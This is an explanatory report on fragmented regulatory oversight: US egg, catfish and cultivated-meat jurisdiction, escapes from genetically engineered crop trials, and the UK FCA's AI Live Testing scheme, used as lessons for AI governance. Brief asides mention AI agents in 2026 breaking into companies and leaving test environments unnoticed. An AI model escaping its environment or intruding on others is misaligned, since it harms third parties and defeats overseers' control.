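A single factory can fall under both agencies. If it makes frozen cheese and pepperoni pizzas, the FDA oversees the cheese pizzas and USDA inspects the pepperoni ones because they contain meat. USDA must approve the pepperoni pizzas' labels before the factory can sell them, while the FDA checks the cheese pizzas' labels only once they are on the market.

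Eggs are more complicated, because the law treats an egg differently once somebody breaks it. Three separate USDA agencies also deal with eggs. USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012), the department's own audit of the 2010 outbreak, describes who did what at the time:

| Place or activity | Agency | Its job in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Barns where hens lay eggs | FDA | Oversee safety |
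| The same barns, at the producer's request | Agricultural Marketing Service (USDA) | Check that the birds have enough space |
| Packing rooms, at the producer's request | Agricultural Marketing Service (USDA) | Grade eggs for quality |
| Storage, transport and carton labels | Food Safety and Inspection Service, or FSIS (USDA) | Enforce rules on temperature and labelling |
| Plants that make liquid, frozen or dried egg | FSIS (USDA) | Inspect for safety |
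| Breeding hens and laboratory samples | Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (USDA) | Help keep breeding flocks free of salmonella; test samples for a fee |

### Constant and occasional inspection

USDA also inspects far more often than the FDA. GAO's *Food Safety* (2020) explains that USDA inspectors examine every carcass in a slaughterhouse and visit meat-processing plants at least once per shift. The FDA has to inspect high-risk American food plants only once every three years, and other plants less often. So a federal inspector visits the pepperoni pizza line every working day, while the cheese pizza line may go years without an inspection. GAO reported in January 2026 that the FDA has missed its legal targets for food inspections since the 2018 fiscal year.

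Daily inspection isn't always better. In a dispute over catfish, FDA officials argued that modern safety rules make companies identify and control their own hazards, and that periodic checks of such a system are more efficient than daily ones. Inspectors also can't see salmonella, but one who visits every day will at least notice when a plant is dirty, if checking cleanliness is part of the job.

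### The 2010 outbreak

In August 2010, egg producers recalled more than 500 million eggs that might have contained salmonella. Officials linked the eggs to more than 1,900 illnesses in 11 states. Wright County Egg, of Galt, Iowa, recalled about 380 million of them. More than 230 million of the recalled eggs had been shipped in cartons with USDA's grade mark.

The FDA had just introduced a rule against this kind of contamination. It made producers test their barns for salmonella and, if a test was positive, either send the eggs to be pasteurised or test the eggs themselves. The rule reached the largest farms in the middle of the outbreak:

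- **9 July 2009:** The FDA issues the egg rule and gives farms with at least 50,000 hens a year to comply.
- **By mid-April 2010:** A USDA laboratory learns that a sample from the company's barns has tested positive for salmonella.
- **Mid-April:** Iowa's agriculture agency makes a 15-minute "courtesy" visit and records no observations.
- **About 1 May:** People probably start to fall ill.
- **May:** USDA graders in the packing plant write in their reports about flies, a rotten smell and egg yolk on the equipment.
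- **9 July:** The large farms' deadline for complying with the rule arrives.
- **About 30 July:** A USDA auditor visits the barns and notices rodents and a lot of manure.
- **13 August:** The recall begins.

The FDA had never inspected the barns before the outbreak. Its inspectors later reported some of the same conditions the auditor had seen and named them as the probable cause of the outbreak. Fox News reported that they also found salmonella in chicken feed at the two Iowa farms involved in the recall.

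### What the graders were there to do

USDA graders worked at one of Wright's packing plants seven days a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The graders checked the size, shell and yolk of the eggs, and producers paid for the service because graded eggs sell at a higher price. USDA told CBS News that grading was not a food safety programme.

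After the recall, food safety campaigners asked why the graders hadn't noticed the vermin. IRE's *Efforts of USDA egg graders called into question following recall* (2010) records USDA's answer that the graders observed only the processing buildings. Strickler and Rand of CBS News found that graders weren't allowed to walk through the henhouses. An auditor did go into the henhouses two weeks before the recall, to check that the hens had enough room in their cages.

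Iowa's agriculture agency misunderstood the graders' job. Its report on the April visit said a full inspection wasn't necessary because there was a "full time USDA inspector on site". That person was a grader, which the state could have found out with a phone call. Unlike the AI incidents of 2026, this case left written evidence that an authority held back because it thought another was already doing the work.

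The marketing service maintained that it vouched only for quality and left safety to the FDA and FSIS, though a shopper who saw a government mark on the carton could hardly have known that. The service's own rules made this position harder to defend. Its graders certified the "condition" of an egg, which federal regulations defined to include fitness for human food, and they weren't allowed to grade eggs they knew to be contaminated. But nobody had to tell them about a positive test.

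### Why the warnings did not reach the FDA

The laboratory that knew about the positive sample kept its results confidential, even from the rest of USDA. Its officials told the auditors that if only their laboratory had to report, producers would send their samples elsewhere. They did not object to a rule covering every laboratory, public or private. The same problem could arise if a law required only some AI evaluators to report dangerous results.

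The FDA's new rule didn't close this gap. It required producers to test, keep records and show them to the FDA on request, but it didn't require them to report a positive result. The FDA could learn of one only by asking, and it had no particular reason to ask a farm it had never visited.

The USDA auditor who visited the barns had no duty to report their condition either. He told the inspector general's staff that such problems were common in laying barns. USDA gave a similar reason for not passing on the graders' observations, calling conditions in the packing plant "routine". The marketing service and the FDA already had an agreement about sharing information on sanitary problems, but staff who see such problems often may not think them worth reporting.

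FSIS, USDA's lead agency for food safety, could have collected these warnings and passed them on, but it regarded eggs in the shell as the FDA's responsibility and hadn't asked how often the FDA visited the barns. The USDA Office of Inspector General traced this attitude to a 1999 plan meant to eliminate eggs as a source of salmonella illness by 2010. The president had ordered the agencies to coordinate. Instead, the FDA took the barns and FSIS took the packing and processing plants, and the plan did not require them to communicate.

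FSIS didn't finish its share of the work. In 2001 it visited 58 egg packing companies and found "less than fair" sanitation at 17, but by 2012 it still hadn't set sanitation standards for packers because it considered eggs a low risk. One marketing service official described a plant that was packing eggs while sewage came up through a floor drain. He stopped the plant from using the grade mark, but the company kept packing ungraded eggs there.

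In October 2011, USDA's lawyers concluded that FSIS had legal authority to inspect laying barns, in coordination with the FDA. FSIS replied that the law let it choose whether to inspect them. The inspector general thought FSIS had a responsibility to inspect them as well as the power. Nobody had settled the question before the outbreak because FSIS had never tried to use the authority.

FSIS also did not always act where its authority was clear. Almost 35% of egg companies, including the one behind the August recall, repeatedly stored eggs at temperatures that let salmonella grow. FSIS did not escalate to seizures or fines, partly because it feared being taken to court.

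The inspector general was right to conclude only that better information sharing might have limited the outbreak. In April, the egg rule did not yet bind large farms. Even under the rule, a producer with a contaminated barn could keep selling eggs while it tested up to 1,000 of them, which could take two weeks. The Wall Street Journal also found it unclear whether the packing plant's problems were related to the contamination. The laboratory result was a much better warning than the graders' notes, and it arrived early enough for the FDA to send someone to investigate.

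### Repairs after the recall

According to CIDRAP's *FDA reports pull back curtain on Salmonella risk at egg farms*, the FDA announced it would inspect about 600 of the largest egg producers within 15 months, starting with those at highest risk. The information problem took longer to fix. In November 2010 an Ohio company recalled 288,000 eggs, 94% of which had received the grade mark because the grader didn't know about a positive test.

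The marketing service then changed its contracts. Companies that pay for grading must now tell the grader immediately when a barn tests positive, explain what they plan to do with the eggs, and be prepared to hold back graded eggs until tests clear them, as CIDRAP's *USDA audit finds communication glitches in egg recalls* describes. The change cost little because it used graders who were already on site, but it covers only companies that choose to buy the service.

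In 2011 the marketing service and the FDA also revised their agreement and set up an online system for referring problems to each other. The FDA trained USDA staff to recognise what to report. A wider agreement between the FDA and 13 USDA agencies followed, but it isn't binding. When the inspector general finished the audit in November 2012, FSIS still had no process for sharing the laboratory's results, although the laboratory had received 320 positive samples in the 15 months to September 2011.

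It is hard to tell how much safer all this made eggs. Investigate Midwest's *New egg safety plan reveals cracks in inspection system* (2013) quotes an FDA official who was pleased with how producers had carried out the egg rule but had no "concrete data" on whether it had reduced salmonella.

### The GAO's long complaint about fragmentation

The GAO has listed federal food safety oversight as a high-risk area since 2007. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) counts 15 federal agencies administering at least 30 laws. The GAO blames this fragmentation for inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and wasted resources. In 2017 it asked the White House to write a national food safety strategy, but in January 2025 White House officials told the GAO they had no plans for one.

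The 2025 report also found that the agencies were missing their own goals. FSIS had aimed for a 4% reduction in the share of poultry samples containing the salmonella types that most often make people ill, but the share rose by 22%. In its January 2026 update, the GAO credited the FDA with completing 41 of the 46 requirements the GAO had examined in a major 2011 food safety law, but criticised it for having no proper process for judging whether the resulting rules prevent illness.

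These figures don't show that fragmentation is the cause. USDA regulates poultry from slaughter onwards, so the rise in salmonella happened within one agency's jurisdiction. In 2024, contaminated cucumbers and cured meats caused two outbreaks with 650 confirmed illnesses between them, but the FDA was clearly responsible for the cucumbers and USDA for the meats. Fragmentation explains the Iowa case better, because several agencies each held part of the evidence.

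The agencies still coordinate one problem at a time. On 9 July 2026, FSIS, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency announced an agreement on drug residues, pesticides and other chemicals in meat, poultry and egg products, according to Daily Intake's *USDA FSIS, FDA and EPA Release MOU Clarifying Interagency Cooperation* (2026).

### Would a single food agency do better?

The GAO has long favoured merging the 15 agencies' food safety work into one body. It repeated this view in 2011 but conceded that the merger would not save much money, according to Food Safety News' *GAO would put consumers at risk, catfish producers say* (2011). A single agency could send inspectors wherever the danger was greatest, instead of inspecting the pepperoni line daily and the cheese line almost never. The public would also know whom to hold responsible. Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents victims of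 food poisoning, made a related argument in *Publisher's Platform* after officials gave conflicting case numbers for Cyclospora, a foodborne parasite. He wants "one accountable body" to bring federal and state reporting together.

The Iowa outbreak supports a merger less than it first appears to, because the laboratory, the graders, the barn auditor and FSIS all belonged to the same department and still didn't tell each other what they knew. A merged agency could easily repeat this failure if its laboratory kept the same confidentiality agreements and its graders had the same narrow job. It would also inherit all 30 laws, including the different inspection schedules for meat and other foods, unless Congress rewrote them.

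Reorganising also takes time away from other work. The FDA combined its human food programmes in October 2024, and its officials later cited that change as one reason they had not finished the 2011 law's requirements. A merger across 15 agencies would presumably disrupt far more. Food Dive doubted in 2019 that "one huge food safety agency" was the answer and expected any legislation to take years.

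### What happened when Congress moved catfish

Catfish inspection is a small-scale test of moving a food from one regulator to another. In 2008 Congress directed USDA to take over catfish inspection from the FDA, which kept almost all other seafood. American catfish farmers supported the move and said that reversing it would endanger consumers. Opponents suspected protectionism, since foreign producers would have to show that their countries' inspection systems matched American standards. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), one speaker argued that the real aim was to keep out imported catfish.

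The safety case was weak. GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2012) found that FSIS had identified a single salmonella outbreak to justify the programme, and that the outbreak wasn't clearly linked to catfish. It also happened before the FDA introduced its seafood safety rules in 1997. The programme would require essentially the same hazard plans as the FDA did. Three agencies might inspect a plant that processed catfish and other fish, because the National Marine Fisheries Service also inspects seafood plants for a fee. The GAO asked Congress to cancel the transfer.

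According to Food Safety News' *GAO blasts moving catfish from FDA to USDA jurisdiction*, USDA spent $15.4 million developing the catfish programme between 2009 and 2011. The Senate later voted 55 to 43 to repeal the programme, but Congress never completed the repeal.

USDA had taken over catfish inspection by December 2016, eight years after Congress ordered the change. Some of the GAO's fears proved exaggerated. GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2016) reports that FSIS had coordinated with the FDA to reduce duplication and cut its estimate of the annual cost from about $14 million to $2.6 million. In 2017 the GAO stopped asking for repeal. But according to Food Safety Magazine (2017), the two agencies still needed to coordinate their tests for drug residues in imported catfish.

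When Congress transferred catfish from one agency to the other, it moved the boundary between them from the line between meat and fish to the line between catfish and other fish. Because a boundary remained, the transfer can't settle whether there should be a single agency. It does show that moving even one product can take a long time, and that a move achieves little when nobody has first identified a risk that the existing regulator is missing.

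### A boundary drawn in advance: meat grown from cells

To make cultivated meat, a company takes cells from an animal, grows them in tanks and turns the result into food. At first, the product didn't fit neatly under either agency, because the FDA knew about growing cells from its work on medical products and USDA knew about meat. In early 2018 a cattle ranchers' association asked USDA to reserve the words "beef" and "meat" for products from animals raised and slaughtered in the traditional way. FDA Law Blog's *USDA and FDA Publish the Terms of Their Joint Regulation* recounts the public argument about jurisdiction that followed. The agencies held a joint public meeting that October, announced a compromise in November and signed a formal agreement on 7 March 2019.

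They divided the work by stage of production:

| Stage | What the company does | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Takes cells from an animal | FDA |
| Cell banking | Stores the cells for later use | FDA |
| Growth | Multiplies the cells and develops them into tissue | FDA |
| Harvest | Removes the cells from the tank | The FDA hands over to FSIS |
| Processing | Makes, packs and labels the food | FSIS |

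The text, which the FDA publishes, sets out the hand-off in some detail:

1. Before a company sells anything, the FDA evaluates its cells, ingredients and production methods, and shares the results with FSIS.
2. The FDA inspects the cell banks and growing tanks as appropriate.
3. At harvest, the FDA gives FSIS the information it needs to decide whether the cells may go into food with USDA's mark of inspection.
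4. From harvest onwards, the company needs a grant of inspection from FSIS, which inspects the plant and approves the labels before sale.

Each agency promises to notify the other if it finds conditions that might make the food unsafe. The FDA handles problems before harvest, FSIS handles those after it, and the two work together on problems at harvest. Each names one liaison officer, and an agency that can't carry out its part must tell the other immediately. The USDA staff who had worrying information about the Iowa barns in 2010 had no instructions this clear.

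Harvest is a good point for a hand-off because a company plans it and can't miss it. An AI agent can leave its test environment without anyone noticing, so a regulator could not rely on the escape to trigger one.

The split applies to cultivated livestock, poultry and catfish. The FDA alone oversees other cultivated seafood, game meat and food for animals, according to FSIS. The agencies had already decided who would oversee seafood but did not announce the decision until 2020, after the GAO complained.

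### The GAO's criticisms of the agreement

The agreement creates no enforceable obligations. Either agency can leave with 60 days' notice, and all work under the agreement depends on available staff and money. The agencies also share information only "as authorized by law", so a confidentiality rule could still prevent one from warning the other.

In 2020 the GAO compared the agreement with seven practices that help agencies work together, such as defining outcomes and clarifying who does what. It found that the agreement only partly followed each one. The agreement provided no way to track progress and no process for making and enforcing joint decisions, and the agencies had not worked out what staff and training they would need. The agreement also left out the states, whose inspectors do much of the country's food safety work.

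The most important gap was at harvest, when oversight passed from one agency to the other. The agencies had promised a more detailed procedure for this step and created a working group to write it. By December 2019, nine months after they signed the agreement, the group had not yet held a formal meeting.

The agencies answered that a general framework was the wrong place for so much detail and that they would put it in a later document. That was a reasonable reply in 2020, when no company was selling the product and nobody knew exactly how a commercial plant would work. Cooperation improved. For example, USDA staff took over part of the drafting on labels when FDA staff had too much other work. The GAO closed its recommendations about the working groups, but its recommendations about the agreement remain open. The agencies were due to review the text by March 2022, but the GAO reports that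 a revised version was still awaiting their approval in December 2025. The FDA's website still carried the 2019 text in September 2026. A Senate bill, the *Fair and Accurate Ingredient Representation on Labels Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give the two departments 90 days to revise the agreement.

### From first approval to commercial scale

In June 2023, USDA gave the first approvals to sell cultivated chicken to Upside Foods and GOOD Meat, which got through the whole process while the detailed procedures were still incomplete. In November 2026, Upside launched its chicken on a commercial scale in California restaurants, offices and universities. Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, reports that the company's 20,000-litre tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year of the product, a blend of cultivated chicken and plant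 ingredients. Before this launch, companies had sold too little for their safety record to show much about how well the hand-off works.

The federal agreement left open what states may do. Florida has banned cultivated meat, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in autumn 2026, ruling that federal inspection law does not override it (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). Texas has a two-year ban on sales. In January 2026 a court let a challenge to that law proceed but refused to suspend the ban in the meantime (DLA Piper, 2026). A company can therefore satisfy both federal agencies and still be unable to sell its chicken in Florida or Texas.

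## Field trials of genetically engineered crops under three agencies

Before a company can sell a genetically engineered crop, it has to test how the crop grows outdoors. No agency has cleared the crop for sale at that stage, but wind, animals and farm machinery can carry its pollen or seeds onto other people's land. The trial then affects neighbours who have no part in it, as AI agents affected the companies they broke into in 2026. The neighbours probably won't notice, because the engineered plants usually look just like ordinary ones.

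Crop developers must tell the US government about a trial before they plant it, a duty that AI developers mostly lack. The government authorised more than 13,000 trials between 1987 and 2007, many covering several plots, so there is a long record of how advance notice works in practice.

### The Coordinated Framework

In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It relied on existing laws rather than a new one, and divided engineered products among agencies according to their use. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) describes the division for crops. USDA assesses whether a crop could harm other plants, which would make it a "plant pest" under the law. The EPA regulates pesticides, including those that plants are engineered to produce. The FDA, which shares responsibility for ordinary food with USDA, evaluates whether the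 crop is safe to eat.

Maize that makes its own insecticide can therefore come under all three. The framework named USDA as the lead agency for plants, but each agency still applied its own law. In 2008, responsibility for a trial plot looked like this:

| Stage | USDA | EPA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | Accepts a notification or issues a permit | Issues a permit if the crop makes a pesticide and its trials cover more than 10 acres in total | Offers a voluntary early safety review |
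| During the trial | Inspects some plots | Leaves most inspections to the states | No routine role |
| After harvest | May inspect for regrowth, which the developer must control | Can act against the sale of an unregistered pesticide | Can act if an unapproved pesticide or additive reaches food |
| After USDA clears the crop | No control without new evidence of harm | Sets conditions for crops that make pesticides | Generally does not monitor |

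Most developers used USDA's notification process, which accounted for 97% of the field trials the agency approved in 2004. A developer with a familiar kind of crop notified USDA at least 30 days before planting and certified that the trial would meet general standards, such as not letting the plants persist after it ended. Riskier crops, including those that make drugs, needed a permit. The developer had to apply 120 days ahead and submit a detailed containment plan. To sell a crop freely, a developer normally petitioned USDA to stop regulating it.

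### ProdiGene's vaccine maize, 2002

The biotechnology company ProdiGene engineered maize to produce a protein for a pig vaccine and ran field trials in Iowa and Nebraska in 2001. Farmers planted soybeans on the same ground the following year. In both states, USDA inspectors found engineered maize growing among the soybeans as what farmers call volunteers, plants that grow from seed left over from an earlier crop.

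In Iowa, the volunteer maize plants might have pollinated ordinary maize nearby, so USDA had 155 acres of it destroyed. In Nebraska, the farmer harvested the soybeans before anyone had removed all the volunteer maize. USDA ordered ProdiGene to hold the soybeans, but they went to a grain elevator and mixed with other harvests. USDA caught the mistake before anything left the elevator, and bought and destroyed about 500,000 bushels, or roughly 13,600 tonnes.

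*Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005), an audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, describes the case without naming the company. It puts the cost of the soybeans at $2.75 million to $3.75 million and attributes the incident to the company's failure to monitor its old plots properly.

ProdiGene paid a $250,000 fine, agreed to reimburse USDA for the soybeans and put $1 million into a trust fund for future clean-ups. USDA needed the company's agreement because, as one of its lawyers told the auditors, it had no legal authority to make developers pay for cleaning up an escape. In 2004 inspectors found signs of another release by ProdiGene. A 2007 settlement barred the company from ever applying to run another trial.

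Between 2000 and 2008, regulators documented six unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, animal feed, or crops meant for food or feed. A government inspection uncovered only one of them, the ProdiGene case.

### LibertyLink rice, 2006

LLRICE 601 was an experimental Bayer CropScience rice engineered to survive the company's Liberty weedkiller. It grew at a research station affiliated with Louisiana State University between 1999 and 2001, and never went on sale. Early in 2006 Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, learned that engineered material had turned up in its ordinary rice. Riceland alerted Bayer, which ran its own tests and told USDA at the end of July.

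USDA announced the discovery in August. That December, Arkansas officials reported engineered material in another company's rice. USDA traced it to a second Bayer variety, LLRICE 604, and stopped farmers from planting the affected seed.

Japan banned American long-grain rice. The European Union, which had recently bought as much as 10% of America's long-grain exports, required tests and turned away so many shipments that the trade effectively ended. An environmental group estimated the worldwide cost at $741 million to $1.285 billion. Farmers sued, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 of them.

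USDA investigated for more than a year. Both engineered varieties had been grown at the Louisiana station, as had the ordinary varieties in which they were later found. But investigators could not show that seeds had mixed there or that pollen had crossed between plots, and USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer or the station. The problems USDA identified included developers' poor records and delays in obtaining seed samples. At the time, USDA could subpoena documents but not seeds or plants. Congress changed this in 2008.

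### Wheat in an Oregon field, 2013

In the spring of 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed a fallow field with glyphosate, a common weedkiller, and some wheat plants survived. Scientists at Oregon State University tested the plants and alerted USDA, which confirmed that they carried a trait Monsanto had engineered. The company had tested glyphosate-resistant wheat in 16 states between 1998 and 2005 and then dropped it. Its last Oregon trial was in 2001, twelve years before the discovery.

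Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat for a few months, though USDA found no sign that any engineered wheat had been sold. Monsanto later paid about $2.4 million to settle farmers' claims. The company suggested sabotage as an explanation. USDA's investigators interviewed nearly 300 people and closed the case in September 2014 without establishing how the wheat had got there.

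On the same day, USDA disclosed that engineered wheat had also come up at a Montana research centre that had hosted trials until 2003. The Montana case is better evidence that monitoring had ended too soon, because the old trial site was the obvious place to look. From 2016, USDA required a permit for every trial of engineered wheat.

### How much harm the escapes did

Federal agencies concluded that none of the six documented releases had harmed human or animal health. Four of them, including the releases of both rice varieties, involved engineered material very similar to material regulators had already reviewed. The USDA cleared LLRICE 601 for unrestricted planting in November 2006, three months after announcing its escape. The FDA had raised no safety concerns about Monsanto's wheat when it reviewed the crop in 2004.

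On this evidence, the losses came mainly from importers that refused even a trace of an unapproved variety. Several academics who commented on USDA's plans in 2007 also blamed American rules, which treated all escapes alike and so made harmless ones look dangerous. Other commenters noted that the law already allows small amounts of pesticide residue and insect parts in food, and thought USDA could set similar tolerances for low-risk engineered crops.

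The argument is convincing about health, at least for the familiar traits. It is less convincing for a vaccine protein like the one in ProdiGene's maize, which stayed out of the food supply because inspectors happened to find it in time. It is also a weaker excuse for the trade losses. Rice farmers had not agreed to take part in Bayer's trials, and they lost their customers whether or not those customers were being reasonable. USDA's review of a trial focused on harm to plants, so it was poorly suited to weighing the risk of lost trade, and the courts dealt with the losses years later.

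Nobody knows how often engineered crops have escaped from field trials. USDA reviewed 712 actual or possible violations from January 2003 to August 2007 and found 98 that might have involved a release into the environment. It concluded that these had done no harm. But evidence in a lawsuit over trials of an engineered golf-course grass showed that the grass had pollinated wild relatives. The developer, Scotts, paid the maximum penalty the law allowed, $500,000, for violations in its trials of the grass.

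### The 2005 audit

Auditors from USDA's inspector general visited 91 trial sites in 22 states and found 13 violations at 11 of them. They considered the number of violations relatively low and were more worried about how little USDA knew.

For some trials, USDA had only the state and county as the location. It kept no list of planted sites, so the auditors had to build one, partly by phoning the companies. Of the 107 sites they chose from it to visit, 30 had never been planted. USDA's published violation rate of 1.6% was low partly because USDA counted every trial it had authorised, including those that never took place.

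After the ProdiGene case, USDA had promised to inspect every plot of drug-producing or industrial crops five times during the growing season and twice the following year. The auditors checked 12 such plots from 2003, and only one had received all five inspections. The other 11 had received 18 of the 55 promised. For trials under the notification route, inspectors completed 485 of the 906 inspections requested.

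USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) was responsible for both approving and inspecting the field trials, but it had split the work between two units. One approved the trials and requested inspections, and the other carried out most of them. The inspectors didn't know how many visits headquarters expected. A regional manager on the inspection side said the unit that requested an inspection should follow up if the report never arrived, but that unit had no procedure for doing so. Neither unit knew how many inspections had taken place.

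So even when the law gave responsibility to a single agency, two offices could still both fail to take it on. The inspector general had already told APHIS in 1994 to keep track of inspection reports.

APHIS accepted most of the audit's 28 recommendations. It began asking for the coordinates of each plot, set up a system to track inspections and had the two units sign an agreement on who did what. But it refused to review containment plans before trials under the notification route, arguing that it knew these crops well and that general standards were enough. The USDA Office of Inspector General called this self-certification, and noted that APHIS's own 2001 study had found some of the plans might be inadequate.

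APHIS had a reasonable case for spending its scientists' time on unfamiliar crops, but the rice and wheat that later disrupted trade were both herbicide-tolerant, one of the most familiar traits. Regulators can understand a trait well and still know little about whether a research station will keep its seed bags separate.

### Who watches the plot afterwards

A trial's risks continue after it ends, so the developer has to destroy or remove the crop and then watch the ground for volunteers, usually through a local farmer paid to run the plot. In September 2003, a year after the ProdiGene case, the auditors visited a plot that had grown a drug-producing crop the year before. The plot was supposed to lie fallow, and the farmer had written in his monitoring record that it had. But he told the auditors that he had planted soybeans there and cut them down the day before they came. USDA had not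 inspected the plot that year.

USDA could also lose track of harvests. One company left more than half a ton of a drug-producing crop at one farm for 15 months and 1.4 tons at another for 17 months while the farmers waited for instructions. USDA did not know because its rules did not require the company to report when it disposed of a harvest.

Another company went bankrupt during the monitoring period and never paid the farmer running its trial. APHIS agreed that the farmer had no legal duty to keep monitoring the field. He did so anyway, but if he had stopped, nobody else would have done it. The auditors recommended that USDA seek the power to make developers prove in advance that they could cover the costs of an escape. APHIS referred the question to the Secretary of Agriculture's office.

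The rice and the wheat turned up five and twelve years after the relevant trials, so even perfect inspections in the year after harvest would have had little chance of catching them. Finding an escape that late takes a genetic test, and the developer is usually the one who knows what to test for. In 2008 USDA still relied on developers to supply test methods and samples voluntarily, and did no routine genetic testing around plots. By then the EPA required developers to provide a quick test before it would register a crop that made its own pesticide, which it began doing after StarLink, a maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells in 2000.

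### What the GAO found in 2008

The three agencies appeared to coordinate fairly well. Their officials held a monthly call on new products, and the agencies issued a joint statement after one escape in 2008. Most of the 22 outside groups that the GAO interviewed did not see coordination as a major problem. Ten officials from these groups thought the Coordinated Framework had worked well, while four wanted to revise it.

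USDA received every trial application, but the FDA still did not use USDA's records to find crops that needed an early safety review. The FDA offered these reviews so that a crop's risks would be known if it escaped. It waited for developers to come forward, and had completed seven reviews since 2006. The GAO recommended a formal agreement to share information about crops that could endanger health, but the two agencies agreed only to explore one.

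The EPA had left most inspections to the states, and neither the agency nor the states treated them as a priority. The EPA didn't collect figures on how many trials the states inspected. EPA officials said that the pesticides then in trials had already passed a safety review. That was a good reason not to worry much about eating them, but it didn't show whether they were staying in the plot.

The GAO also wanted the three agencies to monitor engineered crops after they went on sale, since no joint programme existed. USDA objected that its rules covered only crops it still regulated, the EPA thought its existing checks were enough, and the FDA considered monitoring unnecessary for food and technically difficult. They agreed to discuss a strategy in case one became necessary.

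In *The Next Generation*, Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued that adapting old laws to engineered crops had not produced adequate oversight. The old laws explain some of the gaps, such as USDA's narrow focus on plant pests, but not why USDA missed inspections it had promised to make under powers it already had.

Those problems persisted. Genetic Literacy Project's *Audit* (2015) reports that eight developers kept running trials despite 260 incidents of non-compliance over two years. Twenty-one years after the first warning about tracking, the inspector general's own report, *Controls over APHIS’ Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, again recommended that the agency keep a complete record of violations and check it before approving new trials.

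### The 2020 rule and the court that struck it down

USDA announced in 2004 that it would revise its rules for engineered organisms, and finished the revision in May 2020. The new rule exempted some plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced. It also ended the notification route, so every trial of a crop still regulated needed a permit.

Farming and food safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California, James Donato, struck the rule down. He found that USDA had made significant errors in adopting the breeding exemptions and in leaving out its authority over "noxious weeds". A law passed in 2000 defines these as any plants that can damage crops, livestock, public health, the environment or the interests of agriculture. That authority could have given USDA grounds to consider risks well beyond plant pests when it set conditions for a trial.

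USDA had said for more than a decade that it should use this authority. The judge wrote that the 2020 rule "does the opposite without so much as a mention of the concerns" (quoted by Hess in *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*). The judge objected that USDA had reversed its position without explaining why, so the ruling does not itself require USDA to use the authority.

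National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* (2024) explains that the ruling that vacated APHIS's 2020 biotechnology rule was not retroactive. Permits and decisions issued under the rule before the ruling remain valid, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The agency restarted permits on 8 January 2025, notifications on 7 February and petitions on 3 March.

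The groups that sued got a mixed result. Some plants that the 2020 rule had exempted need USDA authorisation again, but developers of familiar crops can also return to the less demanding notification process that the auditors criticised in 2005.

USDA is again deciding petitions crop by crop. On 9 November 2026 it announced a petition for an engineered maize (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). In August it stopped regulating an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). Supporters of engineered chestnuts hope to restore the species to eastern forests, where blight killed billions of trees in the twentieth century. The new trees are meant to spread, and USDA will have no further control over them unless new evidence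 shows that they harm other plants or are noxious weeds.

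## Live testing of AI supervised by Britain's financial regulator

USDA received notice of every crop trial but often saw little of what happened in the field. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers, tries to monitor the AI trials it knows about more closely. Under a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing, FCA staff review a firm's AI system with the firm before launch, then help assess how it performs with real customers. A trial of an agent that can make payments, for example, is a planned field test.

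### Why the FCA set it up

The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) cites a survey of 118 financial firms, 75% of which already used AI, mostly for internal work. In January 2025, the FCA had promised the prime minister that it would rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. Firms then wanted to know how those rules applied to a system that can give different answers to the same question.

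Many firms also had AI projects that worked in demonstrations but never launched, partly because of uncertainty about the rules. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports broad support for the scheme, but only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. Many of the others came from consultancies, technology companies and other businesses that could gain from wider use of AI.

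### Who can join and what they must show

Firms that sell financial products can apply, and so can companies whose AI models matter to financial services. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, published in January 2026, an applicant needs:

- a developed prototype that it plans to launch within a few months
- a list of the AI-specific risks it has identified
- some testing already done
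- a way to test the live system against clearly defined risks
- evidence that principles of AI governance influenced the design
- willingness to share its findings with the FCA and Advai, a London company that provides the scheme's technical support

The project must also be likely to further the FCA's objectives and have the potential to help the British economy grow. The FCA planned to take only five to ten firms at a time, so it can turn away applicants that meet every condition.

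The testing requirement seems to have become looser. In April 2025 the FCA proposed that firms demonstrate "effective" testing before applying, but the 2026 terms require only "some" testing. The selection panel may still reject a badly tested system, but an applicant can't tell from the terms how much testing is enough.

### How a test runs and ends

A test has three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
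2. **Framework validation.** They examine whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring plans address those risks.
3. **Testing and evaluation.** The firm uses the system with real customers and monitors the agreed risks. It then assesses the results jointly with the FCA.

The FCA gives the example of a lender that uses AI to decide on loans. The lender might track approval rates, interest rates and defaults across customer groups and regions. To limit the damage from a mistake, it could cap the number of loans during the test, have staff review decisions and agree on a "stop button" procedure.

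The firm monitors the test, and the FCA "may ask" to see the data. The FCA therefore depends heavily on what the firm notices, as American regulators depended on AI developers in 2026. But the FCA and the firm have at least discussed beforehand what to look for.

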